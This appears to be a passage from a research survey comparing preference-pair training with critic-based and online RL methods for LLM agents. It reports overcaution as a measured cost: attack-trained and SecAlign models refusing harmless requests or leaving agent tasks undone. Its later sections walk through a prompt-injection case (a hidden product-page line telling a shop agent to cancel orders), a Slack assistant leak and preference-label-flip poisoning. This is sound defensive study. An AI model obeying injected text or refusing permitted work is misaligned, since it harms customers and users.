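GRPO replaces the critic, a learned value function, with a comparison between attempts, as *TSR* (2026) explains. If three of eight shop conversations succeed, GRPO gives every action in the successful ones an advantage of about +1.3 and every action in the failed ones about −0.8, including sensible look-ups. Outperforming GRPO therefore does not show that a method outperforms agents trained with value functions.

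### Q-values from tree search

In *Enhancing Decision-Making for LLM Agents via Step-Level Q-Value Models*, Zhai, Yang and colleagues estimate values with Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many continuations of the same task. Each round starts at the beginning of the task and repeatedly moves to the next state $s$ with the highest

$$V(s)+\sqrt{\frac{\eta\ln N(p)}{N(s)}},$$

where $N$ counts visits, $p$ is the state before $s$, and $\eta$ controls how strongly the search favours rarely visited states. When it reaches the edge of the explored tree, the agent tries five new actions and plays on to the end. The final reward then updates the average value of every state on the path. Each task gets up to 30 rounds, and the search stops early if an attempt earns the full reward.

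The preference pairs come from the finished tree. At each step of the best attempt, the action taken is the chosen one, and the alternative with the lowest estimated Q-value is the rejected one. A separate 1.3-billion-parameter model learns from these pairs through DPO. At inference, the agent proposes five actions at each step, and the separate model selects the one with the highest log-ratio, which is used in place of the Q-value.

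The agent in the main test was Phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters. HotPotQA asks questions that require searching Wikipedia.

| Method | WebShop | HotPotQA |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| SFT on successful attempts | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| ETO (DPO on whole trajectories) | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Best of five attempts, picked by true reward | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Q-value model | 0.61 | 0.35 |

All the trained methods used data from the same tree search, but the Q-value model could choose among five actions at each step, while the ETO agent took its first. When Zhai and colleagues trained the Q-value model on pairs of whole trajectories instead of single actions, it scored 0.50 on WebShop with the same five candidates, slightly below ETO. The gain therefore seems to come from labelling single actions. This supports using single-action pairs in general, including written ones, if their labels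 are as reliable as those from tree search. Each benchmark had only 100 test questions, so the lead over ETO on HotPotQA amounts to eight questions.

A separate scorer can also help an agent that the developer cannot retrain. The scorer trained on Phi-3-mini's attempts raised GPT-4-turbo's performance from 0.58 to 0.64 on WebShop and from 0.44 to 0.50 on HotPotQA.

Agent Q (Putta et al., 2024) is a related hybrid for web tasks. It also uses tree search to rank actions, but it trains the agent itself on the resulting pairs with DPO. Because it combines value estimates with preference pairs, its results aren't evidence for one over the other.

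### A critic that sees the answer

*SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest direct test. The agent, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, writes a Python function for a simulated colleague whose first message leaves out important details. It has up to ten rounds to ask about them, and it succeeds if the function passes ten hidden tests. The SWEET-RL method and the baseline, which applied DPO to pairs of whole conversations, learned from the same 15,000 stored conversations.

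SWEET-RL first trains a critic, a second language model that also sees the reference solution $c$. The critic estimates the advantage of a reply $a$ with $L$ tokens as

$$A(s,a)=\frac1L\sum_{l=1}^{L}\log\frac{\pi_{\text{critic}}(a^l\mid s,a^{<l},c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^l\mid s,a^{<l},c)}.$$

Training raises the total advantage that the critic assigns to the better conversation in each pair relative to the worse one. The agent, which never sees the solution, then samples 16 replies at each turn, and the critic ranks them. A random reply from the top half becomes the chosen action, and one from the bottom half becomes the rejected action. Ordinary DPO then trains the agent on these action pairs.

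In a second task, agents designed web pages and were scored on how often their page was closer to a reference page than GPT-4o's was.

| Training | Programming success | Web design win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 33.8% |
| SFT on successful conversations | 28.2% | 38.6% |
| DPO on whole conversations | 34.4% | 42.8% |
| SWEET-RL | 40.4% | 48.2% |
| SWEET-RL, critic without the solution | 31.2% | not reported |

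On programming, the agent trained with the critic scored about six points higher than the one trained with whole-conversation DPO when the critic had access to the solution, but three points lower when it did not. DPO also did better with only 3,000 training samples, because the critic needed more data to become reliable. Zhou and colleagues also tried a conventional value function, which predicted the chance of success from the conversation and the solution, but it was worse at picking good replies than the critic they adopted.

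These results favour using a critic when the developer has many recorded attempts and knows the right answers. A shop has both if it keeps old conversations and the orders they were about. But a developer could also show those answers to a generator that writes bad actions, and *SWEET-RL* doesn't test this. Its DPO baseline pairs whole conversations, the form of DPO that handles credit assignment worst.

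### Values from stored attempts

Value functions can sometimes be trained without new attempts. *Digi-Q* trains an agent to operate an Android phone from screenshots, using an earlier agent's recorded attempts, 1,296 at shopping tasks and 1,008 at general tasks. Training requires no further use of the phone.

The method first trains a vision-language model to predict whether an action will visibly change the screen, which teaches the model to focus on actions. Small layers on top of the frozen model then learn Q-values by TD learning. Finally, the agent proposes 16 actions for each recorded state and learns to imitate the one with the highest Q-value, as long as its advantage is positive.

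On the shopping tasks, this agent succeeded 58.0% of the time, compared with 43.8% for imitation of successful attempts and 57.3% for an online method that kept collecting new attempts. On the general tasks, the online method succeeded 74.5% of the time and this agent 71.2%. Each test had 96 tasks, and another model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, judged success.

The ablations show that such a method can easily fail. On the shopping tasks, replacing TD learning with Monte Carlo regression lowered success to 37.5%, and skipping the first stage lowered it to 31.9%. With the same critic, a standard policy gradient reached only 37.5%, and imitating recorded actions weighted by their advantages reached only 19.4%, less than the agent that produced the recordings.

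*Digi-Q* attributes the policy gradient's instability to training against actions with negative advantages. DPO also trains against rejected actions, whereas the final stage of *Digi-Q* trains only on the best action. The main results show that a critic can learn from about a thousand attempts, but they include no DPO agent, so they don't show that using a critic works better than training on preference pairs.

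### PPO, GRPO and the missing DPO runs

PPO normally treats each token as an action. In *Turn-PPO*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) instead had the critic estimate one value per turn, so each reply gets a single advantage. They tested it on WebShop and on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The table shows average rewards, which are on different scales for the two tasks.

| Task and model | GRPO | PPO by token | PPO by turn |
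|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B without long reasoning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B with long reasoning | crashed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-3B | crashed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-7B | crashed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

The main benefit of the critic here was stability. Where GRPO didn't crash, turn-level PPO led by only 0.02 or 0.03. Li and colleagues blame the crashes on noisy advantage estimates and on giving every turn in an attempt the same advantage. PPO training could also fail after small changes to the policy's or the critic's learning rate.

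Li and colleagues did not run DPO, and scores from other papers can't substitute for a direct comparison with PPO. Their 1.7-billion-parameter PPO model scored 0.80 on WebShop, while Jung and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 agent scored 72.5 out of 100 after training against a failure agent. The smaller model's higher score can't be credited to PPO alone, because Li and colleagues' prompt also gave the agent detailed shopping advice, such as not searching more than twice and not being too strict about the product description.

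Jung and colleagues compared PPO with preference training, using Llama-2-7B. Their failure-agent method beat PPO by 10.3 points on both ScienceWorld test sets, where the PPO scores come from earlier papers. On WebShop and InterCodeSQL, which had 200 test tasks each, it beat PPO by only 2.5 and 1.4 points, and PPO beat ETO by 1.2 and 3.0 points. The case for preference pairs over PPO therefore depends on small differences and on the failure agent's contribution.

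On the retail tasks of τ-bench, Chen and Yuille report 41.4% for Agentic-DPO and 40.0% for GRPO with the same model. This suggests that single-action pairs can match online training without running the environment, but the comparison doesn't test value functions.

### A critic that writes its predictions

Most critics estimate how well an action will turn out as a single number. *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (NLAC; Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the number with a short text containing a prediction of what will happen next and a judgement of whether the action was a good choice. In one τ-bench conversation, a customer wants to make "a couple of exchanges", and the agent is about to change the first item, although the rules allow only one such change. The critic predicts that the second request will fail, and the agent uses this criticism to revise its action, first asking the customer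 about other changes.

The critic learns through a version of TD learning in words. After an action, the model sees what actually happened next and predicts the rest. It combines the two into one description, which becomes the training target for the prediction it should have made before seeing the result:

$$d_t^{\text{target}}=B(r_t,s_{t+1},d_{t+1}).$$

Here $d_{t+1}$ is the predicted future from the next state, and the model uses the prompt $B$ to merge this prediction with the observed step. The agent then learns to produce the improved action directly, without first reading a criticism. One language model plays every role, with different prompts.

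NLAC improves the agent's own action, so it needs no expert, whereas an adversarial generator takes an expert's action and makes it worse. The agent's original and revised actions would make a natural preference pair, but Hong and colleagues train only on the revised action and include no DPO baseline.

| Model and training | Hard maths | 20 Questions | τ-bench retail | τ-bench airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
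| Qwen2.5-7B, PPO | 52.3 | 17.2 | 31 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 52.5 | 18.4 | 32 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, NLAC | 56.2 | 26.0 | 42 | 22 |
| QwQ-32B, PPO | 73.4 | 24.0 | 52 | 41 |
| QwQ-32B, GRPO | 71.8 | 25.6 | 49 | 39 |
| QwQ-32B, NLAC | 72.7 | 32.1 | 56 | 43 |

The scores are percentages. NLAC scored highest on every multi-turn task, including the airline tasks, which none of the agents had trained on. With the larger model, PPO scored highest on maths, where each problem takes a single answer and there is no later step to predict. PPO and GRPO were within three points of each other throughout. GRPO finished every benchmark, so the crashes in Li and colleagues' experiments are not inevitable.

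For the smaller model, rewriting actions mattered most on the retail tasks. When Hong and colleagues instead had it sample four actions and imitate the one the critic rated highest, it scored only 29 there, below PPO. On the other three tasks, this simpler version kept most or all of the gain over PPO. The method also has a serious weakness, because in every run training eventually made the model lose its ability to follow the prompts for its other roles, and the score collapsed to zero. Hong and colleagues stopped training before this happened. Extra loss terms prevented the collapse but did not noticeably improve final scores.

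### What the methods cost

The table leaves out the frozen reference policy that DPO needs. "Attempts" means complete runs through a task.

| Method | Attempts used for training | Extra models in training | Source of the training signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs from a prompted generator | None beyond the expert's | Generator and checker | Expert actions and written rules |
| Agentic-DPO | None beyond the expert's | None | Expert actions |
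| Failure agent, WebShop | About 9,700 | Second agent | Expert trajectories and rewards |
| Step-level Q-values | Up to 30 search rounds per task | Scorer with 1.3 billion parameters | Rewards |
| SWEET-RL, programming | 15,000, recorded beforehand | Critic with 8 billion parameters | Rewards and reference solutions |
| Digi-Q, shopping | 1,296, recorded beforehand | Mostly frozen critic | Verdicts from another model |
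| Turn-level PPO, WebShop | About 51,200 | Critic built from a language model | Rewards |

The PPO figure assumes that each of 200 training steps collects a new batch of 256 attempts. With up to ten actions per attempt, that is up to about half a million actions. At the speeds Yu and colleagues measured for a 4-billion-parameter model, running them one after another would take 18 to 35 days. In customer service, a second language model usually has to play the customer, which adds computation to every attempt.

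Generated pairs require models to read and write text instead. Suppose a developer uses all 3,786 training examples in Chen and Yuille's τ-bench pool, and each takes 5,000 tokens to describe. If one model writes a bad action for each example and another checks it, they read about 38 million tokens and, with 100-token replies, write fewer than 1 million. This is little computation compared with half a million actions, each of which may also require the agent to read a long history. Obtaining the expert trajectories, which PPO, *Digi-Q* and NLAC don't need, is likely to take more work than generating the pairs.

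Hardware figures are harder to compare because the papers report different measures. Chen and Yuille trained on four A6000 graphics processors. Hong and colleagues used 64 H20 processors for up to 48 hours per benchmark, or about 3,000 processor-hours. Zhai and colleagues trained their scorer on a single A40, while fine-tuning the agent took two larger A100s. Their method saves computation in training but needs more in use, because the agent has to write five candidate actions at every step.

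The Q-value model needs relatively little data. On HotPotQA, fewer than 400 pairs from about 250 questions were enough for a clear improvement. But 250 questions take up to 7,500 rounds of tree search, and each round has to return to an earlier state, which isn't possible in a live online shop.

### Larger models and longer tasks

Most of these agents are open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The largest model trained in these studies was Llama-3.1-70B, on the programming task in *SWEET-RL*. With that model, the critic's lead over DPO was 3.8 points, compared with 6.0 for the 8-billion-parameter model, although the larger model learned from conversations that the smaller one had produced. NLAC's lead over PPO on the τ-bench retail tasks also shrank, from 11 points with the 7-billion-parameter model to 4 with the 32-billion-parameter model. Stronger agents may gain less from a better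 critic, but two comparisons are too few to establish a trend.

The tasks were also short. WebShop and the programming conversations end after about ten turns, and HotPotQA after seven. Longer tasks should hurt DPO on whole trajectories and give a critic's errors more steps to spread across. Training on pairs of single actions avoids both problems but requires good actions for many more kinds of state.

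Developers usually train agents for multi-turn tasks with online reinforcement learning. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) describes GRPO as especially common and cites GLM-4.5 as a large agentic model trained with methods from the PPO family. This suggests that developers with enough computing power will use it to generate new attempts, often without training a critic. It doesn't show whether written pairs would have worked as well, because none of the comparisons above tests them on the strongest agents of 2026.

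## How this differs from adversarial attacks on agents

The comparisons so far assume that nobody is trying to mislead the agent. Security researchers use "adversarial" for the opposite situation, in which an outsider tries to make a working agent misbehave. An adversarial generator is the developer's own tool and never interacts with customers. Several training methods combine features of both, so it helps to check which model in each method is adversarial and what it is adversarial to.

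### Two ways to a cancelled order

If the generator writes `cancel_order(customer="C17")` as a bad response to the exchange request, the call goes into a training file as the rejected action and does not change anyone's order.

Now suppose the agent is at work, and a seller of rival bottles has hidden a line in a product page telling AI agents to cancel orders for other brands. The agent has opened the catalogue, so the line is already part of its state. If the agent obeys, the customer loses a real order. The hidden line is a *prompt injection*, an attempt to make a model treat text from an untrusted source as an instruction.

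The bad action, a cancellation, is the same in both cases. The generator supplies it as $a^-$ without changing the state $s$, whereas the attacker changes $s$ to get the agent to choose the cancellation itself.

| Question | Adversarial generator | Attack on an agent |
|---|---|---|
| What does the adversary produce? | A worse action, for use as a rejected output | A harmful input, such as a hidden instruction |
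| Does the agent act on it? | No, it only trains on the text | Yes, if the attack works |
| When does the adversary operate? | During training | Usually while the agent is in use |
| What counts as success? | A plausible mistake that the agent learns to avoid | The agent does what the attacker wants |
| Who gains? | The developer and the customers | The attacker |

An attack can succeed even if the agent also completes the user's task, as Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) point out in *Meta-SecAlign*. For example, the shop agent might exchange the right bottle and then cancel another of the customer's orders. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, describe a real case in which a message in a public Slack channel could make Slack's AI assistant leak text from private channels.

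### An attacker that writes prompts

In *Adversarial Preference Learning for Robust LLM Alignment*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) train one model to attack another, but only during training. The attacker takes a prompt from a preference dataset and rewrites it in eight ways. Each new prompt $x'$ gets the score

$$R(x')=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{def}}(y^-\mid x')}{\pi_{\text{def}}(y^+\mid x')}-\alpha\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x')},$$

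where $\pi_{\text{def}}$ is the model under attack (the defender), and $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the dataset's preferred and rejected replies. The score is high if the prompt tempts the defender towards the bad reply. The second term subtracts part of the temptation that the reference model would also feel, and $\alpha=0.2$ worked best.

DPO then trains the attacker to prefer its highest-scoring prompt to its lowest-scoring one, and the defender to prefer $y^+$ to $y^-$ when given the highest-scoring prompt. The attacker is adversarial to the defender, but it writes only the prompts. The defender's rejected replies, $y^-$, come from the dataset.

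The table gives results for Mistral-7B, in percent. The "optimised" attacks use the model's gradients to search for text that breaks its defences.

| Further training | Direct harmful requests that succeeded | Optimised attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3 | 67.5 | 20.0 |
| DPO on the original prompts | 32.5 | 58.8 | 29.3 |
| DPO with a fixed attacker | 31.3 | 55.0 | 31.6 |
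| DPO with a trained attacker | 11.3 | 41.3 | 40.9 |

A fixed attacker added little to ordinary DPO, so the benefit came mainly from letting the attacker adapt. But the model also refused twice as many harmless requests as before. A shop agent this cautious would turn away many honest customers. With Llama-3-8B, which already resisted most attacks, the full method did no better than ordinary DPO on direct requests (6.25% for both), although it still helped against some other attacks.

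### A client who is hard to coach

*Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trains a coach to help people change their habits, together with a simulated client who makes the coach's job harder. At chosen points in a conversation, the coach and client take turns trying three replies each, which gives 81 possible endings after four steps. A language model scores every coach reply from 1 to 5 on three coaching skills, and the method averages later scores backwards to give each utterance a Q-value for each skill.

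One coach reply beats another if it is at least as good on every skill and better on at least one. The rule is reversed for the client, so the chosen utterance is the one after which the coach does worse. The client is adversarial to the coach, which has to answer it during training, but it behaves like a reluctant or upset person and doesn't insert hidden instructions. The coach's rejected replies are weaker ones that it produced itself.

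Long and colleagues tested the coaches against the client from the eighth round of training. The coach trained with a changing client averaged 4.25, compared with 3.10 for one trained with a fixed client and 3.33 for GPT-5.5 with the scoring rules in its prompt. The test favoured the first coach because the client came from its own training run. Against three unfamiliar clients, it scored 0.07 and 0.09 higher than the prompted GPT-5.5 on two and no higher on the third. Adapting the client clearly prepares a coach for that client, but there is little evidence that it prepares the coach for other difficult people.

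### A good answer to the wrong instruction

SecAlign, a defence against prompt injection, combines hostile inputs with rejected outputs and uses no adversarial model. A script takes a request with accompanying data and inserts an instruction from an unrelated training example into the data. The chosen answer responds to the original request, while the rejected answer responds to the inserted instruction and is the correct answer from the other example. The rejected answer resembles a boundary failure, since it would be right if the user had asked for it.

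StruQ, an older defence, uses SFT on similar inputs with only the good answers. Against Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the most effective attack worked 97% of the time with no defence, 45% after StruQ and 8% after SecAlign. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the figures were 89%, 27% and 1%. This is strong evidence that showing a model what to avoid, as well as what to do, helps. However, the test was narrow. It used 208 requests without tools, and an attack counted as successful only if the reply began with one particular word.

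The same defence seriously harmed performance on agent tasks. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen and colleagues applied it to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and tested the resulting model on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tool use with and without injections.

| Training | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 59.8% | 14.7% |
| SecAlign | 6.2% | 0% |
| Own answers, injections at the end | 15.5% | 0% |
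| GPT-5's answers, injections at the start or end | 57.7% | 7.7% |
| Own answers, injections at the start or end | 84.5% | 1.9% |

SecAlign originally always put the injected instruction at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whichever instruction came last. In AgentDojo, that was often the user's request, and the agent gave an empty reply. The attack rate alone is misleading because an agent that does nothing is also safe from injections. Moving about half of the injections to the start stopped the model from relying on position as a shortcut. Balancing messages and tool calls would similarly remove the shop agent's shortcut.

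In the last two rows, training on answers from GPT-5, the stronger model, gave a less secure and less capable agent than training on answers from the agent's own model. On InjecAgent, another test of tool use, attacks succeeded 28.5% of the time with GPT-5's answers and 0.5% with the own model's answers. This suggests that training text should be in the agent's own style, but GPT-5 wrote both the chosen and the rejected answers, so the effect of the rejected ones alone is unknown.

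The rise from 59.8% to 84.5% seems peculiar to this Llama model, which often looped or failed to call tools. Three other models lost one or two points. The improved method, Meta-SecAlign, also leaves models highly vulnerable to some attacks. Attack text optimised against the 70-billion-parameter model still succeeded 47.1% of the time on requests without tools.

### A hostile participant in a debate

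*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) studies a task where preference pairs helped much less. A model reads several people's opinions on a policy and writes a consensus statement. Each attack replaces one participant's opinion with text meant to swing the statement. For DPO, the input contains the hostile text. The chosen answer is the statement the model wrote without that text, and the rejected answer is the "polluted" statement it wrote with it.

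The adversary is the hostile participant, represented by a collection of 40 handwritten texts. The model being trained produces the polluted statement, so the statement is an on-policy negative, and no generator is used to write deliberately bad ones.

With no defence, a single hostile text changed the statement's stance in 57.9% of cases. DPO combined with either of two further defences lowered this to 46–47%. A different system lowered it to 20.2% by deleting suspicious opinions, converting the rest into a fixed format, and using reinforcement learning to teach the model to count the votes before writing. That system also changed the stance in about 15% of cases without an attack.

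DPO may have done so much worse here than in *SecAlign* because the task is different. A shop agent can ignore every instruction on a product page, but a model that summarises a debate has to consider every participant's text, including the hostile participant's. Counting votes gives the model an explicit rule for doing this, while preference pairs only imply one.

Reinforcement learning can also train agents directly on hostile inputs. The survey *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes ARLAS, in which an attacker hides harmful instructions in tool outputs while the agent learns to resist them. *ToolHazard* (2026) rewards an agent for completing the user's task and penalises it for obeying injected instructions. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026) also trains an attacker alongside the agent, and uses training against a fixed attacker as a baseline.

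### Why ordinary pairs may not protect the agent

A pair built from an honest conversation compares two actions in the state $s$, not in $s'$, the same state with a hostile line added. An agent could learn never to cancel an order in $s$ and still obey an instruction to cancel in $s'$.

Some protection may carry over to attacks. Suppose the agent cancels with probability 0.001 in the honest state, and training on ordinary pairs reduces this to 0.0001. If a hostile line multiplies the odds of cancelling by 10,000, the agent cancels 91% of the time without the training and 50% with it. These numbers are invented, and they assume that the line has the same effect on both agents and that the attacker asks for an action the pairs covered. Pairs about cancellations would not protect against an instruction to reveal the customer's address.

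In *SecAlign*, attacks succeeded at rates of 89% and 97% against models that had already been through their makers' commercial alignment training, and Chen and colleagues conclude that such training can't stop injections at all. That is too strong as a general rule, because ordinary DPO cut the success rate of direct requests from 56.3% to 32.5% in Wang and colleagues' experiments. But the training pairs in those experiments already concerned harmful replies, so they were close to the test, and the success rate of optimised attacks fell only from 67.5% to 58.8%. Nobody appears to have trained an agent on generated bad tool calls and then tested it with injections.

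Hostile training inputs may not need to closely resemble the agent's work. Meta-SecAlign was trained on general requests without tool calls, and it still protected agents that used tools. A shop could therefore add a modest number of pairs in which the state contains hostile text, the chosen action follows the customer's request, and the rejected action follows the injected instruction. It would also need pairs in which similar text comes from the customer, or the agent might start to ignore customers.

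### Does safety training survive later training?

An agent can also do harm when nobody is attacking it. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, studied this with ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a language model simulates the tools. In one task, a user asks for a larger dose of a patient's medicine without saying how much larger. Before training, Qwen 2.5 7B made up a dose and entered it. After safety training, it asked the user for the amount. The shop agent faces a similar choice between guessing and looking up the order.

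Plaut collected attempts at every task from 27 language models. Two judge models, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-5 mini, scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and, separately, for helpfulness. Each pair consisted of two whole attempts at the same task whose scores differed by at least 2. The rejected attempts were therefore real failures by various models rather than deliberately generated ones.

Plaut then trained four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters using DPO on safety, helpfulness, one after the other, or both together. Each run used half of the tasks for training and the other half for testing, and the test scores came from the judge that had not supplied the training scores. Plaut repeated everything with three random splits.

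To measure how much safety survived, let $f_S$ be the average safety score after safety training alone, $f_H$ the score after helpfulness training alone, and $f_{SH}$ the score after safety training followed by helpfulness training. The surviving share is

$$\frac{f_{SH}-f_H}{f_S-f_H}.$$

It averaged 84% at both strengths of the DPO penalty and ranged from 64% to just over 100% across models. Plaut had expected a large loss because earlier studies of chatbots had found that further training, even on harmless data, could weaken a model's refusals.

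In the opposite order, only 11% of the helpfulness remained at one penalty strength and 4% at the other. Safety training outweighed helpfulness training in both orders, which suggests that the safety pairs had a stronger effect in this experiment and that the order mattered less. Plaut also can't rule out that the helpfulness training was ineffective.

Safer agents were also less helpful. Across training runs, a straight line relating the change in safety to the change in helpfulness explained 77% of the variation. Training for both at once moved the models along the same line, even though the data included attempts that scored well on both, such as gathering information with tools before acting. This may be because the combined training had far fewer pairs. A developer who wants the shop agent to look up the order and then finish the exchange should check both scores, because safety pairs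 may teach it to stop and ask instead.

The study tests fairly small models on one benchmark, and most of the requests are legitimate. It gives no reason to expect resistance to injections to persist equally well through later training.

### Swapped labels

An attacker can also target the training data. Swapping the chosen and rejected actions throughout a preference file makes the same training code teach the bad behaviour. Pathmanathan and Huang did this to obtain a model that writes bad answers. Swapping the labels in a file of hard negatives would be especially harmful, because those mistakes are meant to look reasonable and an agent that made them might go unnoticed for a long time.

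Swapping a few preference labels at random does less damage than a targeted attack. Let $m$ be the DPO margin under the correct labels. A correct pair raises $m$ with weight $\sigma(-m)$ and a swapped copy lowers it with weight $\sigma(m)$, so the swapped copy has more effect as the agent learns the right preference. If 10% of otherwise identical pairs are swapped, the two effects balance at $m=\log 9\approx2.2$, where the agent has still moved towards the right action. But an attacker who swaps every pair about one kind of state can reverse the agent's behaviour there and leave the rest of its training intact.

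Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, propose a defence against such targeted swaps. They analyse a simplified policy that scores each action by a weighted sum of fixed features $\psi(s,a)$. The two weights above always add up to 1, so swapping a pair changes its gradient by the same amount throughout training:

$$\beta\big[\psi(s,a^+)-\psi(s,a^-)\big].$$

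The length of this vector doesn't depend on which action carries the "chosen" label, so a developer can calculate how much damage swapping each pair's labels could do without knowing whether anyone has swapped them. One version of the defence, Trim-K, deletes the $K$ pairs that could do the most damage, where $K$ is the largest number of swaps the developer expects. A softer version keeps these pairs but gives them less weight. Yang and colleagues prove a limit on how far any $K$ swaps can then move the gradient from its value on clean data.

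The limit includes the harm done by deleting sound pairs, and hard trimming helps most when the attacker has concentrated on the high-impact pairs. The proofs don't cover full language models, and the experiments with small nonlinear policies are only a first step towards them. For agents, trimming could also throw out some of the most useful training data. The pairs that can do the most damage are those whose two actions have very different features, and Razin and colleagues' findings favour these same pairs for avoiding likelihood displacement.

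Restricting access is a simpler precaution. *CoER* (2026) trains an attacker and a defender against each other, and its ethics statement recommends releasing the attacker, its prompts and its output only with safeguards suited to research that others could misuse. The same reasoning applies to a large file of plausible bad actions, which someone could use to train a harmful agent even without the good actions.

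Trim-K can't detect a file in which every label is wrong, because reversing every label doesn't change its scores. A developer can catch that with a few dozen hand-checked pairs stored separately from the training data. If the trained agent prefers the wrong action in most of them, someone has probably reversed the labels.
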